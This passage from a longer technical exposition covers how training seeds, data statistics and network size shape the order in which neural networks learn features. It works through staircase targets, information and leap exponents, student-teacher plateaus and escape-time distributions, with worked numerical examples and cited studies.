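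None of the three papers covers matrices whose strengths differ by a small amount that may shrink as the dimension grows. For $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{d}$, the swap formula suggests swaps on about 22% of seeds when the gap is $2/\ln d$. In a million dimensions, that gap is 14%. The gap that gives this swap rate shrinks so slowly with dimension that a 14% gap could remain a near-tie in quite large problems. This is only a heuristic, because the formula treats the features as independent, whereas the estimates in tensor PCA interact.

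### Groups that keep their order

Even when the seed decides some of the order, it rarely decides all of it. Suppose four features have growth rates of 2, 1.02, 1 and 0.5, with one random amplitude each and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. On all but a few seeds in a million, the first feature is learned before the middle two and the last is learned after them. But the middle two swap on about 41% of seeds, so the data determine only a partial order.

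If we compared complete sequences, two runs would match only about 52% of the time, and we might conclude that the order hardly repeats. But nearly every pair of runs would match if we treated the middle features as one group. The table of living things also has a tie, between the two finer distinctions at the end of its order.

Symmetry can also produce such groups. One example is the rotations and reflections of a regular heptagon, with one-hot inputs. Apart from the trivial representation, this symmetry group has one representation of size 1, which separates rotations from reflections, and three of size 2, which correspond to the three frequencies of addition modulo 7. For combining two operations, the formula of Marchetti and colleagues gives a score of 1 to the smaller representation and 0.71 to each of the larger ones. For sequences of five operations, the scores are 1 and 0.25. The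 smaller representation should therefore be learned first. Relabelling the rotations exchanges the other three, so each is equally likely to come next.

Groups aren't always this distinct. Suppose each of five features is 5% stronger than the next, again with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. Neighbours swap on about 30% of seeds. Grouping each feature with its neighbours would put all five together, even though the strongest and weakest differ by about 22% and swap on only 3% of seeds. No division into groups describes this well, so it is more informative to record, for every pair of features, the fraction of seeds on which one comes before the other.

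## Features that cannot be learned until others have been

Some features hardly grow until the network has learned another one. The seed then has much less influence on the order than it does in a race, because no starting weights of typical size can cause the dependent feature to be learned first.

### The staircase target

Let every input be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the target be

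$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) calls this kind of target a staircase because each term adds one input to the term before it.

We can check whether an input is useful on its own by multiplying it by the target and averaging the result. For $x_1$, the product is $1 + x_2 + x_2x_3$, which averages 1. For $x_2$, it is $x_1x_2 + x_1 + x_1x_3$, which averages 0. The average for $x_3$ is also 0, so at the start only $x_1$ correlates with the target. But if we multiply the target by $x_1x_2$, we get $x_2 + 1 + x_3$, which averages 1. So $x_2$ is useful to a neuron that already responds to $x_1$.

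The same averages appear in the gradient. Take a neuron with outgoing weight 1, and suppose that the first three derivatives of its response each average 1 over the irrelevant inputs. While its weights on the three relevant inputs are small and the network's output is near zero, the largest terms are

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} \approx 1, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} \approx w_1, \qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt} \approx w_1w_2.$$

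With 10,000 inputs, a typical starting weight is 0.01, so the initial pushes on $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. By the time $w_1$ reaches 0.5, the push on $w_2$ is 0.5 and the push on $w_3$ is about 0.07. If $w_1$ starts at three times its typical size under some seed, the initial push on $w_2$ is still only 0.03. $w_1$ would have to start at a hundred times its typical size for the initial push on $w_2$ to match the push on $w_1$.

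If the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the pushes on the three weights are $w_2w_3$, $w_1w_3$ and $w_1w_2$, each initially about 0.0001. If the weights are equal, each follows $dw/dt = w^2$ and grows rapidly only at about time 100, whereas the staircase is learned in a few units of time.

Abbe and colleagues studied which targets a very wide two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, $d$, using each example once. They proved that the network can learn a target only if its terms can be listed so that each adds at most one new input. The target $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ fails because its second term adds both $x_2$ and $x_3$. As $d$ grows, the starting weights on these inputs, $w_2$ and $w_3$, shrink to zero. In the limit, each can grow only if the other is nonzero, so both stay at exactly zero.

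Their condition is also nearly sufficient, but a network can fail to learn a target that meets it if the target has symmetries. In $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$, each term adds at most one new input. But inputs 1 and 2 have interchangeable roles, as do 3 and 4, so in the limit every neuron gives equal weights to 1 and 2 and equal weights to 3 and 4. The network therefore treats $x_1x_3$, which is in the target, the same as $x_2x_3$, which is not. Abbe and colleagues proved that almost all choices of the terms' coefficients avoid such failures.

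They also trained networks of 100 neurons on a four-term staircase with 100 inputs. Averaged over ten runs, the networks learned the terms from shortest to longest, closely following the theory. (An average could hide a reversal in a single run.)

### The information exponent

How long a feature takes to find depends on how much of it the network can detect from a random start. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, measured this for problems with one hidden direction. Let $m$ be the overlap between the learner's estimate and that direction, and write the average loss as a power series in $m$:

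$$\phi(m) = \phi(0) - c\,m^k + \dots, \qquad c > 0.$$

The information exponent $k$ is the power of the first nonzero term after the constant. The overlap $m$ initially grows at a rate proportional to $m^{k-1}$, so with a higher exponent it grows more slowly near the start, when $m$ is small.

For example, let $z$ be a Gaussian input along the hidden direction, and let the learner use the same function as the target. The target $z^3$ has information exponent 1 because it correlates with $z$, with $\mathbb{E}[z^3\cdot z] = 3$. Subtracting $3z$ removes this correlation, and the result is also uncorrelated with $z^2$, so $z^3-3z$ has exponent 3.

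The table gives the number of examples needed with $N$ inputs, ignoring constants and extra logarithmic factors.

| Information exponent | Example target | Examples needed | With 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z$ | $N$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $z^2-1$ | $N\log N$ | 7,000 |
| 3 | $z^3-3z$ | $N^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | $z^4-6z^2+3$ | $N^3$ | 1,000,000,000 |

For exponent 3, the starting overlap is around $1/\sqrt{N}$, so gradient flow takes a time proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ to escape. SGD also has to take steps smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, or the noise from individual examples drowns out the weak signal. Together, these two factors raise the number of steps from the basic $N$ to $N^2$.

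The theorem assumes that the learner uses each example once and keeps its weights at a fixed length. It also requires a positive starting overlap, an average loss that falls all the way from $m=0$ to $m=1$, and limits on the gradient noise. Under these conditions, when the exponent is 2 or more, the initial search takes up nearly all the training. Once the overlap is substantial, the rest of the learning takes a number of steps at most proportional to $N$.

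### Leap complexity

The information exponent describes only the first escape. For targets with several terms, *SGD learning on neural networks* defines leap complexity. We list the terms in some order and find the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds. The leap is the smallest such number over all possible orders. With Gaussian inputs, powers count too, so $z^3-3z$ has a leap of 3.

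For instance, take

$$x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7.$$

In the order shown, the terms add one, two and four inputs, and no other order makes the largest addition smaller, so the leap is 4. The conjecture is that each stage takes about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, where $L$ is the number of inputs the network must find together, again ignoring logarithmic factors. A leap of 2 therefore takes few more steps than a leap of 1. This fits with the earlier proof about $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, because the extra logarithm means that a number of examples strictly proportional to $d$ is not enough to learn the target.

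The leap doesn't always determine the full order. In $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$, the single inputs are equally strong and can be learned in any order, but the product should be learned last.

The conjecture covers fully connected networks with independent $\pm1$ or Gaussian inputs, a target that depends on a fixed number of those inputs, and examples used only once. It excludes exceptional strengths like those in the symmetric case. The proof covers only two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and certain nested products, trained one layer at a time with limits on the size of the weights during training. A neuron finds the relevant inputs only if its starting weights have suitable signs. With two nested products of distinct inputs, for example, about a quarter of the neurons have them, so the seed still affects which neurons find the relevant inputs.

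With a fixed step size, the proof also gives longer times for the early stages than the conjecture does. If the leaps are 2 and then 4, its bound for the first stage is about $d^2$ steps, which falls to about $d$ only if the step size changes between stages. The first stage seems to take about $d$ steps in ordinary training even without that change, but no one has explained why.

In simulations, the stages came in the expected order. A network with 100 inputs learned a target with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, and the loss fell at each leap. In five-layer networks trained on a target with leaps of 1, 2 and 3, the plateaus became clearer as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 400. Training on a three-term staircase target showed no saddles, so a prerequisite order can hold even when the loss curve has no visible stages.

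### When the early feature is really needed

An early feature may come first without helping the later one. With the removal test described earlier, we can find out whether it helps. The conjecture gives these step counts for 1,000 inputs:

| Target | Steps to learn the last term | Steps without the $x_1$ term |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $x_1+x_2x_3x_4$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

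Both networks learn $x_1$ first on practically every seed. But $x_1$ is a prerequisite only in the first target, where learning it leaves two inputs to find instead of three. In the second, it is just much faster to learn. The order in which the features appear therefore can't show whether $x_1$ is a prerequisite.

Even in the first target, the network could eventually learn $x_1x_2x_3$ without first learning a prerequisite, but it would take longer, and the delay grows with the number of inputs.

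The early term also has to be strong enough to help. For the target $c\,x_1+x_1x_2$, the simplified equations become

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = c+w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1.$$

If both weights start at 0.01, they take 4.6 units of time to reach a combined size of 2 when $c=0$, and about 1.1 when $c=1$. When $c=0.001$, they still take 4.6, because the push from $x_1$ is weaker than the push the two weights already give each other. So we can't identify a prerequisite from the form of the target alone.

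The training method also matters. According to *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), networks that train on each batch just twice can get past the limits set by the information exponent and the leap. The first step on an example with label $y$ moves a neuron's weights by an amount that depends on $y$. The neuron's response to the same example then depends on $y$ too, so the second gradient can contain $y^2$.

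Squaring the label $y=z^3-3z$ lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, because the squared label correlates with $z^2-1$. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) defines the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It remains high for some targets, such as $z^2e^{-z^2}$, for which *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives a generative exponent of 4. Transforming the label doesn't help with the bare product $x_1x_2x_3$ either, because its labels are always $+1$ or $-1$, so their squares are always 1.

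### Means before correlations

Real data rarely come with a list of terms, but we can sort their patterns by how many inputs each one involves. The mean of a pixel involves one input, a covariance involves two, and higher-order statistics involve three or more.

Suppose a neuron has to separate two equally common classes with labels $y=\pm1$. While the network's output is near zero, its incoming weights follow

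$$\frac{dw}{dt} \propto c_1\mathbb{E}[yx] + c_2\mathbb{E}[y(w\cdot x)x] + \tfrac{1}{2}c_3\mathbb{E}[y(w\cdot x)^2x] + \dots,$$

where the $c$'s are derivatives of its response at zero. The first average is proportional to the difference between the class means. The second involves pairs of inputs, and the third involves triples. If $w\cdot x$ is around 0.01 and the patterns are otherwise equally strong, the second term is about a hundred times smaller than the first, and the third is about 20,000 times smaller.

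In *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity* (2023), Refinetti and colleagues proposed that networks generally use low-order statistics first. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes their calculation for a single-neuron classifier, whose decisions depend first on the class means, then also on the covariances, and only later on higher-order statistics. Refinetti and colleagues also trained networks on a series of artificial datasets that imitated real data more and more closely. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real data as networks trained on real data.

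Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed this design by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. In one test, they adjusted each pixel's distribution to match another class, which can leave a dog recognizable as a dog. The networks tended to assign the edited images to the other class between about steps 16 and 4,096, most strongly around step 512. In another test, the researchers generated images that kept only the means and covariances of each class. The artificial versions of small photographs looked nothing like the original classes to a person, but the networks classified them well early in training and worse later.

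Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of words and word sequences play the same role in text as means and higher-order statistics. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) or pairs of tokens. The loss on this text fell, then rose, as with the images. It later fell again because the models learned to pick up the text's patterns from the context.

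Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions among larger groups of tokens. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and tested it on copies that kept only interactions among up to a certain number of tokens. The model's loss was similar on all the copies for about 20 epochs. It stopped falling after about 60 epochs on the copies limited to small interactions, but kept falling on those with larger ones. The curves average five runs that all started from the same weights, so they don't show whether the order holds across different starting weights.

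In a simpler model trained on artificial four-token interactions, the loss plateaued at the levels of the best two-token and three-token approximations. The last layer began to change first and the first layer last. Rende and colleagues' equations for a two-layer version suggest that this happens because the first layer's gradient is proportional to the second layer's weights, so the first layer can barely learn until those weights have grown. In this explanation, one layer depends on another, which isn't quite the same as one feature of the data depending on another.

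More recent work finds this order in other settings. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) splits images into waves and finds that networks use the waves' amplitudes, which carry the pairwise correlations, before their phases, which carry the higher-order ones. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same order in networks that generate images by removing noise.

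None of this shows that low-order statistics are prerequisites. Grafting and deleting statistics at test time shows which ones a trained network uses, but the removal test requires training on data without them. If the classes differ both in their means along one direction and in triples of unrelated inputs, as in $x_1+x_2x_3x_4$, learning the means doesn't make the triples easier to find. *Position* (2026) raises another possibility, that networks learn common patterns first and that common patterns in natural data happen to have simple statistics.

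### Context Staircase

A language model represents each token by a list of adjustable numbers called its embedding. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) found that when these numbers start small, they first reflect simple statistics of the token, then statistics that involve more of its context.

They call these statistics signatures. A token's zeroth-order signature is the distribution of correct answers when that token is present. The first-order signature also depends on one other token, the second-order signature on two others, and so on. If the starting weights are typically of size $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is now the embedding size, the order-$m$ contribution to the initial gradient is about $d^{-m\gamma}$ times the zeroth-order contribution. For $d=100$ and $\gamma=1$, the first-order contribution is about a hundredth of the zeroth-order one, and the second-order contribution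 is about a ten-thousandth.

When a network learned to add two numbers, the embeddings first formed an ordered line. This matches their zeroth-order signatures, since nearby numbers lead to similar sums. Later, the embeddings also separated odd from even numbers, a pattern that appears in the first-order signatures.

In modular addition, this order delays learning. Adding 0, 1 and 2 to any number modulo 3 gives each possible answer once, so every number has the same zeroth-order signature. In Yao and colleagues' modular task, the embeddings all turned in nearly the same direction at first. The network made little progress until the first-order signatures took effect, because its small initial weights had suppressed the only statistics it could use to solve the task.

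In this case, the network eventually learned from the first-order signatures even though the zeroth-order ones contained nothing that distinguished the numbers. It therefore did not need useful low-order information to learn higher-order information. Learning from the higher orders is delayed mainly because the embeddings must grow first. The seed still affects what the network learns within an order, because changing it can make the embeddings align with different frequencies of the same signatures.

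In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained networks to add $L$ numbers modulo a fixed number, using neurons that raise the sum of the numbers' embeddings to the power $K$. Squaring the sum of two embeddings produces a product of the two, but squaring the sum of three never produces a product of all three. The networks could not learn the higher-order pattern when $K$ was smaller than $L$, but they succeeded when $K$ was at least as large as $L$.

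## High-dimensional limits and specialization plateaus

The number of inputs, $d$, has so far mattered mainly because it sets how small a neuron's starting overlap with a hidden feature is. It also affects how much two runs with different seeds can differ. A network with a million inputs has far more random starting weights than one with a hundred, but quantities that average over all those weights vary less between seeds.

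### Self-averaging

Take two lists of $d$ independent standard normal draws, $w$ and $v$, and define their overlap as

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i.$$

The products are negative as often as positive, so they mostly cancel. The overlap has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 for 100 entries and 0.001 for a million. A list's overlap with itself has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/d}$, or about 0.0014 for a million entries. Drawing new lists with another seed changes every entry but barely changes either overlap. The fluctuations between seeds vanish as the system grows, which is called self-averaging.

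If training depended only on overlaps like these, large networks with different seeds would follow nearly the same loss curve. Saad and Solla (1995) analysed a model whose training does depend only on such overlaps in *Exact solution for on-line learning in multilayer neural networks*.

### The student-teacher model

The model consists of two networks, a teacher and a student, each with one hidden layer. The teacher has fixed weights and labels random Gaussian inputs. The student takes a single SGD step on each labelled example.

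For an input $x$, student neuron $j$ receives a total input of $w_j\cdot x/\sqrt{d}$, and teacher neuron $r$ receives $w^*_r\cdot x/\sqrt{d}$. Because $x$ is Gaussian, these totals are also Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps

$$M_{jr} = \frac{w_j\cdot w^*_r}{d}, \qquad Q_{jl} = \frac{w_j\cdot w_l}{d}.$$

The average loss therefore depends on the student's weights only through $M$ and $Q$. If each network is a single linear neuron and the teacher's overlap with itself is 1, the mean squared error is $Q-2M+1$. A student with $Q=1$ and $M=0.6$ has an error of 0.8, whatever its individual weights are.

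The overlaps are the model's order parameters, the few numbers needed to describe training. If each network has a million inputs and two hidden neurons, the student has two million incoming weights but only seven changing order parameters. Four are overlaps with the teacher's neurons, and three are overlaps among the student's own neurons.

Each example changes an overlap by an amount of order $1/d$, so Saad and Solla measured time as the number of examples divided by $d$. Over one unit of time, or $d$ steps, the systematic parts of these changes add up to order 1, while the random parts mostly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{d}\times 1/d = 1/\sqrt{d}$. As $d$ grows, the random part disappears, and the overlaps follow deterministic differential equations. The random steps still lengthen the weights slightly, and these increases add up predictably instead of canceling, so the equations for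 $Q$ contain an extra term.

*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks in the teacher-student setup* (Goldt and colleagues, 2019) later made this argument rigorous for students of fixed width. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) extended the proof to widths and learning rates that change with $d$. In a student of fixed width, a learning rate that shrinks as $d$ grows lets the error go to zero, while a constant one leaves a residual error if the labels are noisy. If the learning rate grows faster than $\sqrt{d}$, the proof no longer guarantees that training follows a deterministic path.

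The proof also limits how far a real run can stray from the equations. For a fixed width and learning rate, the expected error after time $\tau$ is at most about

$$\frac{e^{C\tau}}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. With $C=1$ and a million inputs, this is 0.003 at time 1 but reaches 1 by time 6.9. The equations are therefore reliable over any fixed length of time in a large enough network, but the theorem says nothing about times that grow like $\ln d$. Runs often need that long to leave a plateau.

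### The specialization plateau

In Saad and Solla's model, the loss can plateau for a long time before its final drop. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) attributes the plateau to a symmetric state in which every student neuron has the same overlap with every teacher neuron. This state is a stationary point of the equations for the overlaps. In it, the student has learned what the teacher's neurons have in common, but none of its own neurons has specialized.

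Say that there are two neurons in each network and all four student-teacher overlaps are about 0.5. Let student neuron 1 have overlaps of $0.5+\delta$ and $0.5-\delta$ with the two teacher neurons, and let student neuron 2 have the reverse. Near the symmetric state, the difference grows as

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \lambda\delta.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a difference of 0.001 takes 4.6 units of time to reach 0.1, and a difference of 0.0001 takes 6.9. The loss hardly changes in the meantime. Swapping the two student neurons turns $\delta$ into $-\delta$ without affecting the outputs, so the loss depends on $\delta$ only through $\delta^2$, which is just 0.0001 when $\delta$ is 0.01.

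The seed determines the size and sign of the first small difference. The size determines how long the plateau lasts, and the sign determines which student neuron ends up matching which teacher neuron. But with every seed, the student learns the shared part first and separates the teacher's neurons later.

The plateau also depends on the inputs. The original equations assume that input components are independent and have equal variance. Yoshida and Okada (*Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, 2019) analysed inputs with other covariance matrices and found that the plateau becomes less conspicuous when the eigenvalues of the covariance are small and widely spread. This effect comes from the data, so it occurs with every seed.

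### Escape times keep their spread

If $d$ were infinite, the random starting overlaps and the difference $\delta$ would be exactly zero, and the equations would predict a plateau that never ends. Real runs escape because $d$ is finite, and their escape time depends on the small random part that self-averaging removes.

Suppose an overlap starts at $|Z|/\sqrt{d}$, where $Z$ is a standard normal draw, and grows at rate $\lambda$ until it reaches 1. The escape time is

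$$T = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln d - \ln|Z|}{\lambda}.$$

This is the escape law for a strict saddle, with a starting size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $\lambda=1$, it gives:

| Inputs | Typical starting overlap | Mean escape time | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.11 | 38% |
| $10^4$ | 0.01 | 5.2 | 1.11 | 21% |
| $10^6$ | 0.001 | 7.5 | 1.11 | 15% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.000001 | 14.5 | 1.11 | 8% |

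Increasing the number of inputs from $10^4$ to $10^6$ reduces the spread of the starting overlap by a factor of ten but doesn't change the standard deviation of the escape time, because escape time depends on the logarithm of the overlap. It would take about $10^{96}$ inputs for the standard deviation to be 1% of the mean escape time.

Adding inputs makes the order of two features more repeatable, although their timing varies as much as before. If the features grow at rates of 3 and 2 from independent random starting values, the slower one is learned first on about 7% of seeds with $10^4$ inputs, 2% with $10^6$ and 0.7% with $10^8$.

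If the information exponent, which measures how faint a feature is from a random start, is three or more, even the relative spread need not shrink. With exponent 3, the overlap grows as $dm/dt=m^2$, and a run with a positive start escapes at about

$$T \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{|Z|}.$$

The middle 80% of these runs escape between times 60 and 800 with $10^4$ inputs, and between 600 and 8,000 with $10^6$. The slowest of them takes about 13 times as long as the fastest in both cases. With exponent 4, the ratio is about 170. (Under gradient flow, the average escape time over all seeds is actually infinite, because runs that start extremely close to zero wait so long. In practice, noise from the training examples would end the longest waits.)

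These are figures for a single neuron, and the spread is much smaller when many neurons can find the same feature.

### Learning a quadratic target

*Escaping mediocrity* (Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) works out the distribution of the escape time for a simple target, the square of the input along one hidden direction. The student also has quadratic neurons, and its weights are kept at a fixed length. It starts near a strict saddle where only one of the $d$ directions leads downhill.

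For a student with one neuron, the excess loss has fallen by a fraction $f$ at time

$$T = \frac{\ln\left(f\,d/Z^2 + 1 - f\right)}{8(1-6\gamma)-4\gamma\Delta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\Delta$ is the variance of errors in the labels. One unit of time is $d/\gamma$ examples. A higher learning rate makes each step larger but also adds noise, which slows the growth of the overlap. The best compromise is $\gamma = 1/(12+\Delta)$, and with clean labels the student learns nothing if $\gamma$ exceeds $1/6$.

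With 3,000 inputs, clean labels and the best learning rate, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 10% after about 51,000 examples if $Z=1$, 39,000 if $Z=2$ and 93,000 if $Z=0.1$.

The paper averages over seeds in two ways. It computes the escape time from the average squared starting overlap, and it also computes each run's escape time and averages those. For a single neuron, the second result is longer by about $0.64/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is again the growth rate of the overlap. This gap does not shrink as $d$ grows, so the escape time is not self-averaging in absolute terms.

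Arnaboldi and colleagues then added the noise from individual examples to their equations. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, repeated runs from the same starting weights followed visibly different paths, but the noise had little effect on the typical escape time. On this task, the deterministic equations predict the escape well if we know the starting overlap.

Extra width speeds up the escape by a limited factor. With clean labels and the best learning rate for each width, an infinitely wide student needs about a sixth as many examples as a single neuron, and the number still grows like $d\ln d$. Width also makes the timing more repeatable. The two averages agree for wide students, as we would expect when many random starts contribute to the same escape.

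*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher with several equally strong neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular. The teacher and student widths stay fixed while the number of inputs grows, and the student's weight vectors can change length.

In a short stage before the plateau, the lengths of the student's weight vectors settle within a time that doesn't depend on $d$. This lowers the loss without aligning the student with the teacher. Each student neuron's overlaps with the teacher then grow exponentially and independently of the other student neurons. The student neuron with the most favorable starting overlap largely determines when the run escapes the plateau.

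The teacher's width affects the wait much more than the student's does. If the teacher has $p^*$ neurons and the student has $p$, the average fraction by which the loss has fallen after time $t$ on the plateau is

$$\frac{4\varepsilon^2\left(e^{16t/p^*}-1\right)}{1+2/p^*-p/(p+2)},$$

with starting overlaps of size $\varepsilon$ and a learning rate proportional to $p$. Take $\varepsilon=0.01$, the natural size for 10,000 inputs. When both networks have three neurons, this fraction reaches 10% at time 1.05. Giving the student 30 neurons reduces the time only to 0.98, while giving both networks six neurons raises it to 1.87.

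All the teacher's directions are equally strong here, so the data don't favour one over another. The student doesn't have to separate them either, because rotating its quadratic neurons into one another doesn't change its output. If the teacher has more than one neuron, there is a continuous family of perfect solutions. Bocchi and colleagues proved that, with a small learning rate, the student reaches the one closest to its starting weights.

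Suppose two student neurons start with overlaps of $(0.01, 0.01)$ and $(-0.01, 0.01)$ with two teacher neurons. They end with overlaps of about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, so each blends both teacher neurons equally. With another seed, where the overlaps start at $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$, each student neuron would specialize in one teacher neuron. The student networks from both seeds compute the teacher's function exactly. The starting overlaps vanish as the number of inputs grows, but their proportions still determine the final weights.

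### Widths that grow with the number of inputs

A very wide hidden layer has many order parameters. For example, with 400 neurons in each network, there are 160,000 student-teacher overlaps. Zhou and colleagues therefore studied the distribution of the overlaps in the limit where the width $k$ and the number of inputs $d$ grow in proportion. In their setup, the student and teacher have the same width and response function, and their outgoing weights are fixed.

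Any response is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and parts of higher degree. The student learns the teacher's linear part first, then its quadratic part. During these stages the overlaps between individual neurons remain small and approximately Gaussian, so the average overlap and the average squared overlap are enough to predict the loss. By the end of these stages, the student has matched the teacher's weights only up to a rotation among the neurons.

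Specialization comes last. It depends on the response's next part that isn't zero, whose degree is 3 for tanh and for ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) and 4 for ReLU. The table gives the number of steps without constant factors, for a learning rate $\eta$:

| What the student learns | Number of steps | With $d=k=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear part | $d/\eta$ | $10^3/\eta$ |
| Quadratic part | $d^2/\eta$ | $10^6/\eta$ |
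| Individual neurons, degree 3 | $k^{5/2}/(\eta\sqrt{\ln k})$ | $10^7/\eta$ |
| Individual neurons, degree 4 | $k^3/(\eta\ln k)$ | $10^8/\eta$ |

(A tanh student skips the quadratic stage, because tanh has no quadratic part.)

Such large gaps make the order hard to disturb. An unusual initialization that made one stage three times faster would not bring the quadratic part ahead of the linear one. The gaps grow as powers of the network's size, whereas the time spent at a strict saddle grows only with the logarithm of $d$. The narrowest gap is between the quadratic part and a degree-3 specialization.

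The earlier stages also help the last one. Learning the linear and quadratic parts restricts the student's weights, and training quickly corrects fluctuations that violate those restrictions, so less noise builds up to interfere with specialization. Zhou and colleagues call this quadratic shielding. They estimate that it lets a ReLU student use a learning rate about 75 times higher and specialize about 75 times sooner, but it doesn't change the powers of $k$. The last stage therefore depends less strongly on the earlier ones than it does in a staircase target, where removing an early term can change how the learning time scales with the number of inputs.

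The response affects what specialization looks like, too:

- A ReLU neuron can align with a teacher neuron or point in the opposite direction, depending on the sign of its starting overlap. Neurons that point the wrong way keep the student from learning the teacher perfectly.
- Tanh neurons eventually all align correctly, though some pairs point in opposite directions for a while and cancel each other's output.
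- ELU neurons align correctly, but several may initially choose the same teacher neuron.

In simulations with up to 560 neurons and as many inputs, the time to specialization grew with size as predicted for responses whose next part had degree 3, 4, 5 or 6. The theory assumes without proof that its averages over overlaps are self-averaging at these widths. It also assumes that the student is trained on each example only once.

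### The amount of data can set the order

In one-pass training, the network sees new data at every step, so features could appear in a fixed order because some need more examples to detect. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) separates the effect of data from that of training time by studying the best solution for a fixed dataset of $N$ sequences. In each sequence, one token contains a hidden signal and the rest are pure noise. Several attention heads have to find the signal, which is a mixture of features with different strengths.

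When $N$ and the token dimension $D$ grow together, the heads change abruptly at critical values of $N/D$. If the features differ in strength, there can be several of these thresholds, and the heads recover the features in order from strongest to weakest. With too little data, heads may still differ because they have fitted different chance patterns in the sample, so different attention patterns alone don't show that heads have specialized in real features.

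In the limit, the overlaps between heads and features settle to fixed values, so the thresholds depend on the data distribution and the strength of the penalty on large weights, not on the particular sample. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics and relies on an assumption that nobody has proved for this problem, though simulations support it. Catteau and colleagues also connect the thresholds to when heads specialize in one-pass training, but distinguish them from delays caused by the training process itself.

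Small BERT language models, which learn to fill in missing words, behaved similarly. Attention heads that track grammatical relations appeared sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes, in curves averaged over five runs. The experiment concerns grammatical structure in general, so it doesn't test whether individual relations appear in the same order on every run.

### When many stages merge into one

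A large network may also have many features to learn. Martin and colleagues studied this case in two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs. The numbers of inputs, hidden neurons, outputs and modes all grow in proportion, with fewer hidden neurons than inputs. As before, $\rho$ sets the scale of the starting weights.

During silent alignment, a mode with singular value $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $e^{2\sigma t}$ once $t$ is moderately large. By $t = 3$, a mode with singular value 2 has grown about 400 times as much as one with singular value 1, though both are still tiny.

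How quickly the strongest $n$ modes separate from the rest depends on the gap $g$ between singular values $n$ and $n+1$. The squared alignment error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2gt}$, up to a constant factor. In a very large network, neighbouring singular values can be almost equal, and the paper's bound then shrinks only as $1/t$. Directions with nearly equal singular values can therefore remain mixed long after those with clearly different values have aligned.

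The loss falls later. As we saw, by time $t=q\ln(1/\rho)$ the network has learned the singular values above $1/(2q)$, and the growth rate explains this threshold. By then, a mode with singular value $x$ would have grown to about

$$\rho\,e^{2xt} = \rho^{\,1-2xq}.$$

As $\rho$ goes to zero, this vanishes if $x<1/(2q)$ and becomes large if $x>1/(2q)$. If the network has too few hidden neurons for all the modes, it learns only those with the largest singular values, as many as its hidden neurons allow.

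Suppose the singular values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, and $\rho=10^{-8}$. The threshold then moves as follows:

| Time | Smallest singular value learned | Share of the loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2 | 100% |
| 7.4 | 1.25 | 23% |
| 9.2 | 1 | 11% |
| 13.8 | 0.67 | 2% |
| 18.4 | 0.5 | 0% |

These values hold in the limit of small $\rho$, and at $10^{-8}$ the curve would be somewhat blurred. Even in the limit, the loss curve has no steps after its initial plateau, although the network learns its modes strictly from strongest to weakest.

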